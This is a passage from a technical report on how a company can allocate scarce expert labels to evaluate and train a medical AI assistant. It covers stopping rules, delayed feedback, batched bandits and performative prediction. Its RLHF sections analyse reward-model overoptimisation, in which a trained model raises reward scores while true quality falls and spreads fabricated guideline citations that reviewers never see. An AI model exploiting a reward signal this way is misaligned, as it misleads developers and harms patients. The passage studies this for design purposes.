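| When the company may look | Margin on either side |
|---|---|
| Once, after 300 labels | 7.8 points |
| Ten planned times, with an equal share of the risk each | 10.0 points |
| After every label, without limit | 16.1 points |

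The confidence sequence needs about 1,530 labels to get back to 7.8 points. This construction is crude, and methods based on betting can give narrower intervals. With only 300 labels, a few planned checks are probably better than constant monitoring with the simple formula.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines confidence sequences with predictions from earlier models' results, and uses those predictions to help choose the next question. *CELEUS* (2026) points out that the pool of questions is itself only a sample. An evaluator can therefore use up the whole pool without reaching the desired precision about future questions, and no stopping rule removes this limit.

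### Trials on language-model evaluations

Arviv and colleagues tested their method on stored results from 206 models that handle images and text, across 31 benchmarks. Stopping once the margin of error fell to 2.5 points cut evaluation by 80%. Stopping when further examples added little precision cut it by 44% and widened the margin by only 0.13 points.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops running trials when a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrower than a chosen width. In nine tests, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item, stopping at a width of 5 points removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

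Both studies used automated scoring, so their savings are in computation rather than doctors' time. Much of Pilditch's saving may come from skipping repeated attempts at the same items, which a company buying one label per answer wouldn't have paid for.

Stopping at a narrow interval can also miss rare failures. With a flat prior, 81 acceptable answers in a row are enough to make a 97% credible interval narrower than 5 percentage points. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 92% chance that 81 random answers include none. When the measured success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. In the flat-prior example, this safeguard would require 416 answers, which would still miss the failure 66% of the time. The nine main tests didn't trigger it, because the lowest success rate was about 5%.

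### When has a classifier learned enough?

In active learning, the natural test is to measure accuracy on separate labeled items and stop when it levels off. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) notes that this requires validation labels, and a company with 300 labels may have few to spare. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of progress that need no extra labels.

*A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker, 2014) proposes stopping once the model's predictions have stabilized. After each round of training, the new model and its predecessor classify the same 2,000 items, which need no labels. Labeling stops when their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ and averaged over the last three pairs of successive models, reaches 0.99.

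They tested this rule on tasks such as filtering spam, sorting news and finding protein names in text. They measured quality with the F-measure, which combines the share of flagged items that belong to the target category with the share of items in that category that get flagged.

| Stopping rule | Average labels | Average F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stable predictions | 2,152 | 81.7 |
| Leveling off of the model's confidence | 2,301 | 78.5 |
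| No uncertain items left near the boundary | 4,477 | 80.9 |
| Accuracy on new labels, plus unchanged predictions | 6,655 | 82.3 |
| Consistent drop in confidence | 21,294 | 62.3 |
| Label everything | 28,509 | 81.3 |

The rule used under 8% of the labels without lowering the average score, but it did worse on some tasks. It scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than training on all the labels for the three tasks of finding biological names, and 6 points higher for newsgroup posts.

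*Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions* (Bloodgood and Grothendieck, 2015) explains part of this success. If κ between two successive models exceeds T, their F-measures on those items differ by at most 4(1 − T)/T, or about 0.04 for T = 0.99. But this limits only the change from one model to the next. More labeling could still have improved the model slowly, or its predictions could be stable and wrong. Rare failures are again a problem, because if one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a set of 2,000 contains only about two.

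Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets with three types of model, using 30 random splits of each dataset. They judged each rule by its total cost:

C = (1 − a) × m × n + j × l

where a is the model's accuracy, m the cost of a mistake, n the number of predictions the model will make, j the number of labels and l the price of each.

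In one example, a model reads 336,000 mammograms a year, a mistake costs $10,742 on average, and a label costs $13.60. One percentage point of accuracy is worth about $36 million, enough to buy 2.65 million labels, so the company should stop labeling late. In another example, an advertiser makes 2,000 predictions, a mistake costs $20, and a label costs $1. One percentage point is worth only $400, so the advertiser should stop as soon as accuracy levels off.

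In the main experiments, which used linear classifiers, the stable-predictions rule and a stricter version that waits until no prediction changes both stopped close to that point in every run. Several other rules stopped while accuracy was still rising quickly. Two rules based on the model's uncertainty stopped in only 11% and 22% of runs, and would have used up most budgets. With neural networks, however, the stable-predictions rule failed to stop on one dataset.

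Even when the costs are known, deciding whether to stop requires an estimate of how much accuracy the next batch will add. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (2007) estimates this from randomly chosen items, which measure progress without bias but usually improve the model less than actively selected ones. With this realistic stopping rule, mixing active and random selection had only a very narrow advantage.

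More recently, researchers have looked for other signals. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes a method that stops labeling when a language model already represents the selected examples smoothly, a sign that they contain little new information. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports on a real project in which an annotator corrected a model's grammatical analyses of medieval Latin and stopped after nine rounds by personal judgment. The share of the model's output that needed correcting and the time per sentence had both leveled off after the fourth round. Both signals take almost no extra work to measure, but the researchers identified them only afterward, so the project didn't test them as stopping rules.

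### Finding nearly everything

In litigation and in systematic reviews of medical research, the goal is often to reach a stated recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that have been found. A model ranks the documents, people read and label those at the top, and the model learns from their labels. It is hard to know when to stop because nobody knows how many relevant documents remain unread.

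Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) observe in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that nobody had tested the existing rules of thumb across a range of recall targets. They propose two rules that estimate recall with methods from survey research, and report that the rules hit a range of targets accurately while substantially reducing the cost of review.

*Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) compares several methods on a collection of medical reviews, with the demanding target of finding every relevant document:

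| Method | Average recall | Share of documents read | Reviews that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of when to stop | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Stop when relevant documents suddenly become scarcer (Knee) | 99.8% | 29% | 83% |
| Estimate the total by sampling (AutoStop) | 99.9% | 63% | 97% |
| Fit a curve to the falling rate of discoveries (IP-H) | 97.0% | 21% | 90% |

The curve-fitting method required a third as much reading as AutoStop but missed the target in one review in ten. A high average recall therefore isn't enough for someone who needs assurance about a single review. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports an average recall of 95.9% for a target of 95%, and the same caution applies. Chao's estimator comes from studies of animal populations. If several searches find many documents only once and few twice, many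 others probably remain unfound.

The medical company faces this problem if it wants to remove nearly all the unacceptable answers from its store of 10,000. Suppose doctors have read the 1,000 most suspicious answers and found 190 unacceptable ones. Recall is at least 95% if no more than ten remain among the other 9,000. To confirm this with 95% confidence, the doctors would have to read about 2,150 of those 9,000, chosen at random, and find no unacceptable ones. That is more than twice as many answers as they read in the original search.

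## What does it cost when expert judgments arrive late?

The stopping rules above, like most of the policies before them, assume that each label arrives before the buyer orders the next. But a doctor's review may take days, and some teams collect reviews in rounds and update their plans only between rounds. If the company wants to know whether patients got better, it may have to wait months.

### A queue of pending reviews

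Suppose the company sends doctors 100 answers a day and each review comes back after two days. The company then chooses each answer without seeing the results for the previous 200. This hardly matters with a budget of 10,000 labels, but with a budget of 300, the company has seen only about 100 results when it sends the last answer.

A rule that always picks the item with the highest score could also request 200 labels for the same answer before any result changes the scores, unless it accounts for overlap between labels as the batch methods do.

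Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how delay affects cumulative regret. Cumulative regret would matter if, for example, the company showed each user an answer from one of its three assistants and had a doctor check it afterward. If each assistant's rate of acceptable answers stays fixed, then

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σᵢ ΔᵢWᵢ

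where Δᵢ is assistant i's gap to the best one, and Wᵢ is the expected value of the largest number of its results pending at any one time. With true rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and at most 200 pending results, the delay adds at most 0.1 × 200 + 0.4 × 200 = 100 unacceptable answers. This limit is the same after 10,000 answers as after a million.

The rates might also change over time, for example because a flu outbreak changes what patients ask. Theorists cover the worst case with adversarial rewards, which may change in any way at all. If f(n) is an algorithm's regret bound over n choices without delay, and W the largest total number of pending results, the bound becomes

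(W + 1) × f(n/(W + 1))

For a typical bound that grows as √n, this multiplies the regret by √(W + 1), or about 14 when 200 results are pending.

The methods behind these two bounds show why the bounds differ. When the rates are fixed, results from the same assistant are interchangeable, whatever day they come from. The company can store each assistant's results and give one to an ordinary bandit algorithm whenever the algorithm needs a result from that assistant. If none are stored, the company keeps using that assistant until a result arrives, so it overuses the assistant by at most the number of pending results.

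This substitution doesn't work when rewards are adversarial, because an old result may no longer describe the assistant. Joulani and colleagues instead run 201 copies of the algorithm, each of which waits for its own result before choosing again. Each copy therefore runs without delayed feedback, but learns from only 1/201 of the data.

When every result shows how all the options would have done, no method can avoid the multiplication. For example, if the rewards change only once every 201 choices, each change comes before the first result from the previous period arrives. Joulani and colleagues had no matching proof for bandits, where a result shows only how the chosen option did, so the factor of 14 is their method's guarantee, and a smaller factor may be possible. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) cites later algorithms for adversarial bandits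 with arbitrary delays, and others designed to do well with both kinds of reward.

Turnaround may vary between reviews, but it must not depend on the verdict. Suppose 80% of answers are acceptable, and doctors return those after one day but take four days to document a problem. After five days, the company has 320 acceptable verdicts and 20 unacceptable ones, so the assistant appears to be 94% accurate. Counting only answers sent at least four days earlier removes this bias.

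Developers who collect preference labels while a language model trains face the same queue. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this online reinforcement learning from human feedback; the offline kind uses labels collected beforehand. The method that Asghari and colleagues tested updates its models after every 64 labels, so a queue of 200 would leave it about three updates behind. Their simulated annotator answered at once, as did the automated judges in most of the other preference experiments above, so those experiments don't measure the effect of delay.

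### Reviews in rounds

A company that collects reviews in rounds sees no results until a round ends. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked how many rounds a policy needs to do nearly as well as one that sees every result immediately. Their policy divides each round equally between two arms. After each round it tests whether one arm is clearly better, and if so it uses only that arm from then on. If the test is still inconclusive when the last round begins, it uses the arm with the higher average for that round.

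The table shows how the largest possible regret grows with the number of choices T, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Largest regret | With T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 116 |
| A result after every choice | T^(1/2) | 100 |

About log₂(ln T) rounds are generally enough to match the last row up to a constant factor, which means three or four rounds for 10,000 to a million choices. Perchet and colleagues proved that no policy with the same number of rounds can do better by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

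The rounds have to grow quickly for this to work. With three rounds and 10,000 choices, the first round ends after 193 choices and the second after 2,683. The first round can't lose more than about 193, because it has only that many choices. If the arms differ by much more than 1/√193, or 0.07, the policy will detect the difference and drop the worse arm. Any gap left in the second round is therefore about 0.07 or less, so that round loses at most 0.07 × 2,683, or about 193 again. Any gap left in the last round is below about 1/√2,683, or 0.019, and 10,000 choices at that gap also lose about 193.

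Equal rounds do much worse when one arm is clearly inferior. With five rounds of 2,000 choices, the policy uses the inferior arm 1,000 times before any results arrive. If the gap is 0.5, that loses 500 acceptable answers. With the recommended schedule, the first round has about 116 choices and loses 29 acceptable answers.

In simulations with normally distributed rewards and a gap of 0.1, the five-round policy had lower regret than UCB2, a standard adaptive algorithm, for T between 10,000 and 40,000. UCB2 used roughly 50 rounds. It usually did better in the other settings, but Perchet and colleagues point out that in a medical trial that measures outcomes after six months, its extra rounds could stretch the trial to 28 years, compared with a year and a half for their policy.

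The theorem requires fixed reward distributions and a T known in advance. If the better assistant gets worse after the policy has committed to it, the policy will not switch back. Perchet and colleagues studied two arms, but *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) shows that on the order of log log T rounds are also enough for more than two. When the gaps between arms are large, full adaptivity allows much lower regret, and a policy needs on the order of log T rounds to match it. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), nobody had previously studied adversarial bandits in rounds.

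When grades arrive late, a company that only wants to pick the best model loses time rather than acceptable answers. In the example with eight checkpoints and 960 grades, sequential halving runs in three rounds. At 100 grades a day with a two-day turnaround, it takes 15.6 days, while an even split takes 11.6. Sequential halving therefore takes four days longer, but it lowers the chance of a wrong pick from 18% to 8% with the same number of grades.

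### Outcomes that take months

When the real outcome takes months to appear, the company may want to use earlier signs of it. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, studied this problem at Spotify, which wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would keep listening to. Spotify measured this by counting the days a user listened during the 60 days after discovering the show. If it waited for that total, it would learn nothing about a new show for two months.

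Their model treats each user's listening as 60 daily results that arrive one at a time. The prior comes from past shows and describes how much listening to expect on each day, how much shows differ, and how strongly the early days predict the later ones. The model combines this prior with the days observed so far to get a posterior for the show's 60-day average. The algorithm then draws one plausible average for each show from its posterior and recommends the show with the highest draw. This method, called Thompson sampling, keeps trying shows that might still be the best.

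Zhang and colleagues measure the usefulness of early results by v, the mutual information (in natural logarithms) between those results and the show's true average, given the complete results already in hand. Their bound on regret is multiplied by e^(−v). In a simple case with one early result per user, many users and no complete results yet, this factor is √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation across shows between the average early result and the average final one. An early signal therefore has to predict the outcome closely to replace much of the waiting. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the bound by only 13%, while 0.8 lowers it by 40% and 0.95 by 69%.

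The prior was fitted on 200 shows and checked on 200 later ones. The predictions were already fairly accurate after ten days. In a randomized test on Spotify's live system, which serves hundreds of millions of users, recommendations that used the early results did significantly better than those that did not. Spotify now uses the method in production.

This is strong evidence for podcasts, but a medical company would have trouble copying the approach. Half of the shows had data from at least 5,800 users. More importantly, to learn which early signs predict long-term patient outcomes, the company would need those outcomes for many earlier assistants, and it has probably released only a few.

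### When the early signal is biased

Without such a record, a company might treat the early signal as the outcome. Suppose 70% of patients who use assistant A are better after three months, compared with 65% for assistant B. But B is more reassuring, so 85% of its users rate its answer as helpful on the same day, compared with 75% for A.

The table shows how confident the company would be that B is better if the ratings came out at exactly these rates. The last column assumes that, in past comparisons, the difference between the gap in ratings and the gap in recovery had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Both columns assume a flat prior on the gap.

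| Ratings per assistant | Treating ratings as outcomes | Allowing for past errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 76% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 83% |

More ratings make the company more certain of the wrong choice. If the company allows for the signal's past errors, it still favors B, but its confidence never rises above 84%, so waiting for actual recoveries keeps some value.

This correction works only if the new assistants resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that new shows come from the same distribution as past shows. If the company trained B to get high ratings, the usual relationship between ratings and recovery may no longer hold, and the correction could be far too small.

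### Stopping while results are pending

Delay also weakens the case for stopping early. Wald's test of a good assistant needed about 31 labels on average. At 100 labels a day with a two-day turnaround, the company will have sent about 231 by the time the 31st result arrives. A preset sample of 50 labels would cost less and finish in two and a half days.

A buyer also has to count the reviews it has ordered but not yet received. In the release decision with a 0.15 probability of a flaw, the first review is worth 3.95 and a second adds only 0.20. If the company forgets that the first is pending, it will value the second at 3.95 and be willing to pay up to that much for it.

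*A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) models a clinical trial that compares a new treatment with the standard one on pairs of patients. At first, the researchers recruit patients without seeing any outcomes. Once outcomes start to arrive, they update their beliefs after each one and decide whether to recruit another pair. When they stop recruiting, they wait for all the pending outcomes before choosing a treatment, so the value of stopping includes what they expect to learn from those outcomes.

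In one of their examples, 1,000 pairs enter the trial before the first outcome arrives, and each pair costs 500. The choice of treatment affects 20,000 later patients. The new treatment's average benefit per patient has a prior mean near zero and a standard deviation of 2,000, and the prior carries as much information as 100 pairs. The first 1,000 pairs are worth about 15.2 million. Committing to another 1,000 in advance isn't worthwhile, because it would add 0.36 million and cost 0.5 million. But the option to add more pairs is worth keeping if the trial can wait for the first outcomes and continue only when the treatments look close.

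The best plan depends on the prior mean. If the new treatment already looks much better or much worse than the standard one, the researchers should not run a trial. If the difference looks somewhat smaller, they should recruit a fixed number of pairs and wait for the outcomes. If the decision is close, they should continue recruiting as outcomes arrive.

Chick and colleagues applied the model to a trial of drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open. The actual trial recruited 529 pairs in about seven months and measured outcomes after a year, so recruitment ended before any one-year outcome was known. For a prior mean near zero, the sequential plan was worth about $20 million more than a trial of that size, and about $10 million more than the best fixed size. The model assumed two million later patients, so those gains are about $10 and $5 per patient. The pending outcomes had at most a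 3% chance of reversing the choice indicated when recruitment stopped.

They also varied the recruitment rate while keeping the one-year wait. With slower recruitment, fewer outcomes were pending at any time, and the sequential plan's advantage over the best fixed size grew. The sequential plan's total value still fell, because the evidence accumulated more slowly. Likewise, a company that sends out fewer answers a day would have more of the results when it makes each choice, but it would reach its final decision later.

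The model doesn't use early signals, and it requires every pending outcome to arrive before the researchers choose. Chick and colleagues leave removing these two limits to future work. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 design by Anderer and colleagues that uses early outcomes to decide whether to stop a trial, but only at one point fixed in advance.

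## What if the labels change the model that produces the next items?

So far, labels have only measured the assistants, but they can also change them, as they are meant to in preference training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a loop in which developers train a reward model on the preference labels collected so far, then train the main model to get high scores from it. They then draw new pairs of answers from the updated main model, and annotators label those pairs for the next round. Developers have used this loop for Claude and for the Llama models.

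Training on the labels breaks two assumptions. The first is that the items come from a fixed distribution. Once training has changed the assistant, labels on 10,000 stored answers describe the earlier model. The second, which the Gittins index relies on, is that an arm changes only when the buyer samples it. If the arms are medical topics, training on labels about children's doses may also change the answers about heart disease.

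### Arms that change over time

In a restless bandit, a model Whittle introduced in 1988, arms can change whether or not anyone samples them. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes the arms' states as following a random process that the buyer knows. An example of such an arm is an annotator who tires during a long session and recovers during a break.

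Finding the best policy for a restless bandit is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder (*Conditions for indexability of restless bandits*, 2020). Whittle's shortcut gives each arm an index, roughly the price per sample at which sampling the arm is as good as leaving it alone. The buyer samples the arms with the highest indices. This is optimal if the budget has to hold only on average, and a reasonable heuristic otherwise. But the Whittle index exists only for some restless bandits, while the Gittins index exists for every classic bandit (*A fast-pivoting algorithm for Whittle's restless bandit index*, 2026). Restless bandits also suit tired annotators better than a model in training, because nobody knows in advance how the next round of training will change the model's answers.

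A buyer who doesn't know how the arms change can give old labels less influence. A sliding-window method uses only the most recent labels. A discounted method multiplies the weight of every old label by a fixed factor whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.98, a label has about 13% of its original weight after 100 more labels arrive.

Suppose about 80% of an assistant's answers are acceptable, and training raises this rate by 5 percentage points every 100 labels. If the company estimates the current rate by averaging the last 300 labels, its typical error is about 8 points, mostly because the old labels are out of date. Averaging the last 30 gives an error of about 7 points, mostly from chance. The error is smallest, at about 5 points, with a window of about 110 labels. Unlike the buyer in the theory, the company knows when it updated its model, so it can start a new window at that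 point.

Besbes and colleagues measure change by a variation budget, V. At each step they take the largest change in any arm's mean reward, and V limits the sum of these changes over the whole run. They compare a policy with an oracle that always picks whichever arm is best at that moment. For K arms and T choices, the lowest worst-case regret grows as

(K × V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

up to a factor logarithmic in K. With three arms, V = 1 and 10,000 choices, this is about 670, compared with about 170 for √(KT), the usual rate for fixed rewards. Both figures leave out constants.

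The formula, leaving out K, comes from dividing the run into blocks of length L. In each block, a randomly chosen arm is better than the rest by about 1/√L, which is too little to detect within the block. Any policy then loses about √L per block, or T/√L in total. The changes between blocks add up to about T/L^(3/2), so a budget of V allows blocks as short as about (T/V)^(2/3). With blocks of that length, the total loss is about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

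Their policy, Rexp3, reaches this rate by running a standard bandit algorithm and restarting it from scratch at fixed intervals (every 691 choices in the example). In simulations with two arms and a constant V, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) adds a second budget for the noise in the rewards, and gives a case with small budgets in which regret grows only as about T^(1/4). Its bounds assume the buyer knows both budgets.

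In the labeling loop, V measures how much training changes the assistant's performance, but not why. Other models cover arms whose rewards rise or fall with use. If the company trains the assistant on its labels about children's doses, the assistant makes fewer mistakes on that topic, so each further label there catches fewer mistakes. When rewards only fall with use and the buyer knows each arm's current rate, always choosing the arm with the highest rate is optimal.

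This rule can fail when arms improve. Suppose annotator A stays at 80% accuracy, while B starts at 60% and gains one percentage point per label up to 95%. Over 100 labels, A gives 80 correct labels and B about 89, but a buyer who looks only at current accuracy never hires B. Over 30 labels, A is the better choice, with 24 correct labels to B's 22. In these models, a label changes only the arm that received it, while training can change every topic at once.

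### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the whole distribution of data depend on the model in use. Let R(θ, θ′) be the average loss of a model with parameters θ′ on the data that arise while model θ is in use. Two kinds of model are then of interest:

- An optimal point has the lowest R(θ, θ), which is a model's loss on the data that it causes itself.
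- A stable point is a θ for which no θ′ has a lower R(θ, θ′), so retraining on the current data would leave the model unchanged.

This example adapts one of theirs. An automated checker shows doctors the predicted chance that an answer is acceptable. Half the answers cite a medical guideline. Without the checker, doctors would accept 70% of those and 30% of the others. The checker has one parameter, θ, and predicts 50% + θ for answers with a citation and 50% − θ for the rest. Each percentage point above 50% in the prediction raises the doctors' acceptance rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points.

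The acceptance rate for answers with a citation is therefore 70% + 0.2θ. Retraining sets the next prediction equal to the current acceptance rate, so the new θ is 20 percentage points plus 0.2 times the old one.

| Checker | Prediction, answers with a citation | Doctors then accept | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| First retraining | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Second retraining | 74% | 74.8% | 0.189 |
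| Stable point | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal point | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable point solves θ = 20 + 0.2θ, which gives θ = 25. The optimal checker overconfidently predicts 83.3% when doctors accept 76.7%. Its error is lower than the stable checker's because its exaggerated predictions make the doctors' verdicts more uniform and therefore easier to predict. A company that wants independent verdicts should avoid the optimal checker. The stable checker matches the verdicts exactly, but its own influence accounts for 5 of the 75 points. Further retraining would never reveal this influence, so the company would have to collect some verdicts from doctors who haven't seen the prediction.

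Each retraining here multiplies the distance to the stable point by 0.2. In general, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the factor is at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data can move per unit of change in the parameters, γ is how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β is how fast its slope can change with the parameters or the data. If the data react too strongly, retraining can go back and forth forever. Suppose the checker predicts how risky a topic is. If it predicts a high risk, developers fix the topic and the errors disappear. If it predicts a low risk, they neglect the topic and the errors return. Retraining then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is wrong every time.

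If the condition holds, ε is small and the loss doesn't change too fast with the data, the stable and optimal points are also close together. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining has no guarantee if any assumption fails. A neural network's loss generally doesn't curve upward everywhere in its parameters, so *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the theory by making the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

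A reward model is stable when it fits the labels on answers from the model it helped train, but those answers can still be bad. If that model refuses every question, the reward model may judge refusals accurately but have learned nothing about useful answers.

### When the main model moves away from the labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains how a single round of labels becomes outdated. The reward model learns from the starting model's answers. As training changes that model, its answers look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less accurate. They keep rising while the quality people see levels off or falls. More labels on the old answers don't solve the problem, because even an unlimited number would only give the best fit to those answers. *Reinforcement Learning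 from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good result.

The decline can become clear over long training. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two models' win rates on a benchmark of general instructions fell by 8 and 9 percentage points between the second and fifth pass through the data. The models continued to improve when a controller kept any one part of the reward signal from dominating.

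But the decline doesn't always happen. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a reward over 100 training steps on questions with known answers. The reward's average stayed 4 to 6 points below the main model's true accuracy throughout, so the main model never learned to inflate it. However, the run was short, the model was small, and requests for medical advice rarely have known answers.

### Fresh labels or old ones?

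The obvious remedy is to label the new answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the full loop of labeling and training four times, using a large reward model instead of annotators to compare answers to 1,000 instructions in each round. Heavy training drove the true quality score below zero after one round, but the score stayed positive after four. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds.

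Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked better than using only the newest. The advice to forget old labels applies to estimating how often the current assistant makes mistakes, because old labels are misleading evidence of that. An old judgment about which of two answers is better is still correct, though less relevant. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) similarly found in theory that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds.

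Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart the main model from the same early version in every round. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overtraining. Restarting fits the theory of performative prediction better, because the new answers depend on the current reward model and not on the whole history of training. These experiments used a main model with only 410 million parameters.

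Fresh answers also account for part of the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported for updating both models every 64 labels. Even retraining them only every 25,600 labels did much better than labeling only the starting model's answers. Earlier algorithms that made frequent updates collapsed after a number of batches, but adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this.

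But fresh answers don't always help. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues trained three models with direct preference optimization, using either pairs of the model's own new answers or existing pairs from a public dataset. The same automated judge labeled both kinds of pairs. The table shows the change in win rate on a standard benchmark, in percentage points.

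| Model | First round, own answers | First round, existing pairs | Second round, own answers | Second round, existing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +9.45 | +3.14 | +12.84 | +0.10 |
| Zephyr 7B | +5.58 | +12.65 | +12.51 | +3.00 |
| Phi-2 | −1.60 | +0.16 | −1.05 | +0.47 |

The second-round figures are for models that trained on existing pairs in the first round. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples and later needs good ones. A weak model's own answers may all be poor in similar ways, so comparing them teaches it little. The experiment suggests that a company with a weak starting model should spend its first labels on answers from a variety of sources. It doesn't show how much labels on a model's own earlier answers are worth, because the existing pairs came from other models.

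### Correcting for selection

Careful selection also makes the labeled answers differ from the full set, even if the model never changes. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 answers look suspicious and 30% of those are unacceptable, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. Overall, 3.9% of the answers are unacceptable. If the doctors label 200 suspicious answers and 100 others, they will find about 61 unacceptable ones, or 20% of the answers they label.

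An importance weight corrects this by counting each label as the number of answers it represents. Each label on a suspicious answer represents 1,000/200 = 5 answers, and each label on an ordinary answer represents 9,000/100 = 90. The 60 unacceptable suspicious answers and the one unacceptable ordinary answer then count as 300 + 90 = 390 answers, or 3.9% of the pool. But the estimate depends heavily on a few labels. There is a 37% chance that the 100 ordinary answers include no unacceptable one, and the estimate would then be about 3%.

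Removing this bias may not improve training. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows how to remove it, and finds that the bias harms simple models such as linear regression but can help keep neural networks from fitting their data too closely. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes this bias from the one caused by overfitting, which makes a model's error look too low on the items it was trained on. Weights that correct for selection don't remove the second bias. The company should use the weights when it measures quality, but test whether they help before using them in training.

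Ackermann and colleagues use the same idea to update old preference labels. If the starting model wrote answers a and b, the weight of that pair for training the current reward model is

w = [P_new(a) × P_new(b)] / [P_old(a) × P_old(b)]

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the starting model and the current one would give each answer. Suppose a style of answer rises from 1% of outputs to 20%. A pair in which both answers have that style gets a weight of about 20² = 400. But only one old pair in 10,000 is of this kind, so a set of 300 old labels will almost certainly contain none. The formula requires only that the old model could have produced the new answers. In practice, it must have produced enough of them for someone to label.

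On a summarization task, Ackermann and colleagues' method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6% without new labels. The weights probably contributed little to this gain, because they were raised to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. A pair that had become a million times more likely would count at most 1.4% more. The method also replaced the reference model, which a penalty keeps the main model close to, with a more recent version. In a separate test with one run per method, that change alone produced about two thirds of the improvement.

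### The case for some random labels

No weight can correct for items that the company never labels. Suppose it sends doctors only answers with a high risk score, and one style of answer, which cites guidelines that don't exist, always gets a low risk score. The reward model then gets no labels on that style, so its scores for that style are guesses based on other answers. If the model overrates the style, the data won't correct the error.

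Training can make the answers in this blind spot much more common. When developers penalize the main model for moving away from a reference model, the best model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(score/k), where k is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model scores answers with false citations 1 unit too high, k is 0.5, and each round uses the latest model as its reference. The odds of a false citation then rise by a factor of e² = 7.4 per round. Over three rounds, the share of outputs with false citations rises from 1% to 7%, 36% and then 80%, and the doctors see none of these answers.

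A minimum rate of random labeling would interrupt this growth. If 30 of the 300 labels in each round go to randomly chosen outputs of the current model, the chance that at least one of the 30 contains a false citation is 26% at the start and 88% after one round of training. After two rounds, about 11 of the 30 would contain one. Random selection also gives every answer a known chance of being labeled, which keeps the importance weights finite and allows an unbiased estimate of overall quality. It remains a poor way to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, unless training makes that failure more common.

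Asghari and colleagues' method has a partial safeguard of this kind. It takes prompts in random order and requests a label for each one, so it chooses only which pair of answers to label, and no common topic goes unlabeled.

Theory gives a rough idea of how many random labels to buy. Rexp3 keeps making a fixed share of its choices at random, because an arm that was bad earlier may have become good. With three arms and V = 1, its formula sets this share at 5% for 10,000 choices and 17% for 300. The formula minimizes worst-case cumulative regret, which isn't the company's goal, so these percentages are only a starting point. A company with a small budget should still expect to spend a larger share of it on random labels than one with a large budget.

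## How has value-of-information analysis worked in medicine?

Health services and research funders face the label buyer's problem on a larger scale. A health service must decide whether to pay for a new treatment, and a funder must decide whether another trial would improve that decision by more than the trial costs. In *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) credit Claxton and Meltzer with formalizing, in 1999 and 2001, the use of value-of-information analysis to set research priorities in healthcare.

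### Adopting a treatment without a significant result

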